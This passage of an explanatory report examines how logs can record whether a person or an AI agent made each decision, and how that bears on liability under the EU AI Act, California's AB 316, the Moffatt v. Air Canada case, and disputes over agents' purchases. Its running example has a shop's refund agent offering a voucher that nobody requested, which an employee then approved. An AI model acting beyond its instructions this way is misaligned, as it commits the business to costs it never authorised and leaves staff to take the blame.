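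The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as assessing a person's credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

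None of the three articles clearly requires a label for who made a decision. Article 12 comes closest. It requires certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits to log who verified a match. Verifying a match is a kind of approval, and the rule doesn't cover who chose what to search for. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

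A regulator could argue that nobody can monitor an agent's operation properly without knowing which choices were its own. That is a reasonable reading of Article 12's purpose, but the wording doesn't require it. In practice, the duty of human oversight may lead companies to keep a similar record. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says an organisational chart isn't enough and looks for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

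The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so none of these duties would apply to it. The shop's main reason to keep a record is that somebody may bring a claim.

### Why "the agent chose it" may excuse nobody

California restricts a company's ability to defend itself against such a claim by proving that nobody asked for the harmful action. Under AB 316, in force since the start of 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused" the harm (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

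AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable automatically, since the injured person still has to prove a claim. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far other people or organisations were at fault. A record of where each decision came from could matter a great deal to those arguments. Suppose an agent deletes a client's files. The company that ran it can't blame the agent's autonomy, but it can use the record to show that the client asked for that folder to be deleted. If the client had named a different folder, the record would help the client.

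*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a tribunal may treat a company that blames its software. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

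Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

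The tribunal never needed to know whether a programmer or software had written the wrong answer, and other evidence mattered much more. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada's contract defence failed because the airline didn't provide a copy of the terms it relied on. Air Canada also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal inferred that this evidence would not have helped the airline. Missing records can therefore count against the company that should have had them.

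This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It also concerned a chatbot that only gave advice, whereas an agent can spend money. Still, it would be odd to hold a company responsible for its software's statements but not for the software's actions.

### Disputes over what an agent bought

Responsibility is less clear when the agent works for the customer. If a shopper's agent buys the wrong blazer, the loss could fall on the shopper, the merchant, the bank or the agent's supplier. One speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies were negotiating liability among themselves and no standards existed for purchases a user didn't intend. Another, Maher, expected customers to complain to the merchant regardless of its terms and conditions.

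Banks usually lack the evidence to decide who is responsible for an agent's purchase. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), reporting on a bankers' conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorised. Signed payment mandates could supply some of this evidence, but proof of what happened doesn't by itself give the user a right to a refund. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, objects that Google's system doesn't help a user whose agent buys something the user didn't approve.

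Under the existing rules, card disputes depend on whether the cardholder authorised the payment. Monica Eaton, whose company Chargebacks911 deals with such disputes, told TechRound that this has no clear answer when an agent is involved, because it depends partly on "what the agent was told, what it inferred". Her distinction is close to the one between specified decisions and discretionary choices. In Britain, the consumer group Which? says it isn't yet known whether the usual card protections cover purchases made within an AI platform.

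PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* (2026) describes a US appeals court's August 2026 decision in a dispute over a shopping agent. The case was decided under a law against unauthorised access to computers. Such a law bears on whether an agent may use a website, but does not settle who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing there.

### Who answers for Ms Ortiz's voucher

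In the shop's case, one voucher could lead to three different arguments.

A record showing that the agent came up with the voucher would probably not help the shop in its dispute with Ms Ortiz. She received an official email from a business she had dealt with and had no reason to doubt it. The law journal article *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses apparent authority, the rule that a business can be bound when its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on its agent. The article suggests that a branded chatbot with an official role can give the impression of authority, and an email from the shop seems at least as convincing. Her claim may still depend on whether she acted on the offer. If she bought a $200 table because of it, she has lost $20, but if she bought nothing, her loss is harder to identify.

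In *Moffatt*, Air Canada had also made a goodwill offer, a C$200 coupon, which it wanted to deduct from the damages. Moffatt hadn't accepted the coupon, and the tribunal refused to deduct it. Likewise, the shop couldn't safely assume that the voucher had settled the missing $6 for delivery.

The record matters much more in the second argument, which is between the shop and its employee. It shows that the request didn't mention a discount, that the agent proposed one, and that the employee approved the whole email. Disciplining the employee for ordering the voucher would therefore be unfair. The shop could fairly ask why the employee didn't notice the voucher, but it would also have to ask whether the screen made it easy to see.

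The shop might also blame the agent's supplier. The record would weaken the shop's case by showing that it had connected a tool for issuing vouchers and had written no rule about them. But if the supplier had promised that the agent would never offer discounts unasked, the same entry would be good evidence that it broke that promise. A single voucher wouldn't be worth a lawsuit, but if the agent had put the offer in 5,000 emails, and 1,000 customers had used it on orders averaging $100, it would have cost the shop $10,000.

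### Recorders in automated cars

Cars already have a device that records whether a person or a machine was in control. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that can keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the date and time, and some include a reason, such as the driver turning the steering wheel. The regulation also requires protection against tampering.

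This works for cars because control passes between the driver and the automated system at a definite moment. Ms Ortiz's refund had no such moment, because a single tool call combined the shop's rule about the card with the agent's decision to leave out delivery. A recorder that could only label the whole call "user" or "agent" would attribute one of those decisions to the wrong party.

A sensor can detect that someone has turned a steering wheel, but someone has to interpret whether "refund Ms Ortiz for the damaged lamp" includes delivery, and two honest people may disagree. Some laws also attach consequences to whether the person or the car was driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for many offences that arise from how an authorised car drives itself. AB 316 gives users of agents no comparable protection.

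Like the car recorder, agent software could still prioritise recording events that need no interpretation, such as the screen displaying a certain paragraph. It could record judgements about what the request meant separately.

Even the record of a clear handover can mislead. Suppose a car asks its driver to take over and crashes two seconds after the driver takes the wheel. The recorder will correctly show that a person was driving, but the driver may not have had time to prevent the crash.

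### Whether records shift blame onto users

Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over an automated system can likewise absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

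A record of who decided could make it easier for the company that sells the agent to shift responsibility to users. The company designs the labels, writes the software that fills them in and usually stores the record. It could label a choice "specified by user" whenever the user's words were vague enough to cover it. It could also cite hundreds of approvals, each with a name and a time, from people who were clicking through prompts late in a session.

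An accurate record can also be lopsided, because it only covers events. It includes the employee's click on "Approve", but not the manager's failure to write a rule about vouchers or the supplier's training that made the model so generous with them. An investigator who reads only the record will therefore find the employee first.

The record can reduce this danger, though not remove it completely. Without a record of who proposed the voucher, the employee is worse off, because ordinary logs already put the employee's name on everything the agent does. A line reading "proposed by: agent" is the employee's best defence. The entry for the employee's approval should also include what the screen showed and for how long.

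Users also need their own copy of the record. Moffatt used a screenshot, rather than Air Canada's logs, to prove what the chatbot had said. An agent could send its user a short receipt after each task, listing the instructions it received and the choices it made. If the receipt included the log's latest fingerprint, the user could later show that the company had changed the log.

The law offers only partial protection. Under AB 316, a company can't blame the agent, but it can still present evidence that someone else, possibly the user, was at fault, and it now has more reason to do so. Courts and employers should therefore treat the label as the start of an inquiry. A user who specified a deletion may have done so because the agent described the folder wrongly. But a user who gave an agent a company credit card and told it to "sort out the office" bears some responsibility for what it bought,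 even though the agent picked every item. Courts and employers should also consider who could have foreseen the outcome and who could have prevented it.

The objection is strongest when one company controls the record and the record counts decisions the user only approved as decisions the user made. Recording approval separately and letting both sides check the record would make the objection much weaker.

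### Privacy and retention

The entries that best show who made a decision are often the most private. To prove that Ms Ortiz never asked for compensation, the shop has to keep her complaint, and the complaint may mention her health or her family.

Sharif proposes keeping raw inputs and outputs out of the audit log and storing only their fingerprints there. A company that needs the text keeps it in a separate system with stricter access controls. This protects privacy, but if the shop deletes the employee's request, the fingerprint proves only that some request existed.

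A fingerprint can also reveal the data it was calculated from. Suppose an entry contains a fingerprint calculated from only a refund's account number and amount. With 100,000 possible accounts and 10,000 possible amounts, there are a billion combinations, and an ordinary computer could try them all within minutes. Adding a secret random value before calculating the fingerprint would prevent this.

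Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one. If a customer asks for erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Sharif would replace the entry with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for the deletion and the original fingerprint, so that a checking program accepts the gap. But a company could also remove an embarrassing entry this way, citing privacy, and the chain would still pass. An outside party should probably have to sign each tombstone. Janus encrypts personal data and destroys the key when someone asks for erasure. The entry becomes unreadable but stays in place, so the link doesn't break.

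The AI Act's six-month minimum is a baseline for companies' retention schedules, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems. Even 12 months might be too short for a lawsuit. The tribunal decided Moffatt's case 15 months after he used the chatbot in November 2022. A company can't reasonably keep every prompt for years in case of a claim, but it can stop deleting the relevant ones as soon as somebody complains. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims.

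One compromise is to keep the short record of choices, sources and approvals for longer than the full conversations. The shop could delete the full text of most complaints after six months and still know that the agent had proposed the voucher. It could no longer prove this to someone who disputed the label, so it might keep the full text for refunds above a certain amount.

The record also shows what employees typed, what they refused and how quickly they approved each email, and an employer could use this data to rank them. Under Article 26, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but that rule wouldn't cover an ordinary refund agent. If employees expect the shop to judge them on speed, they will have less reason to read an email to the end before approving it.
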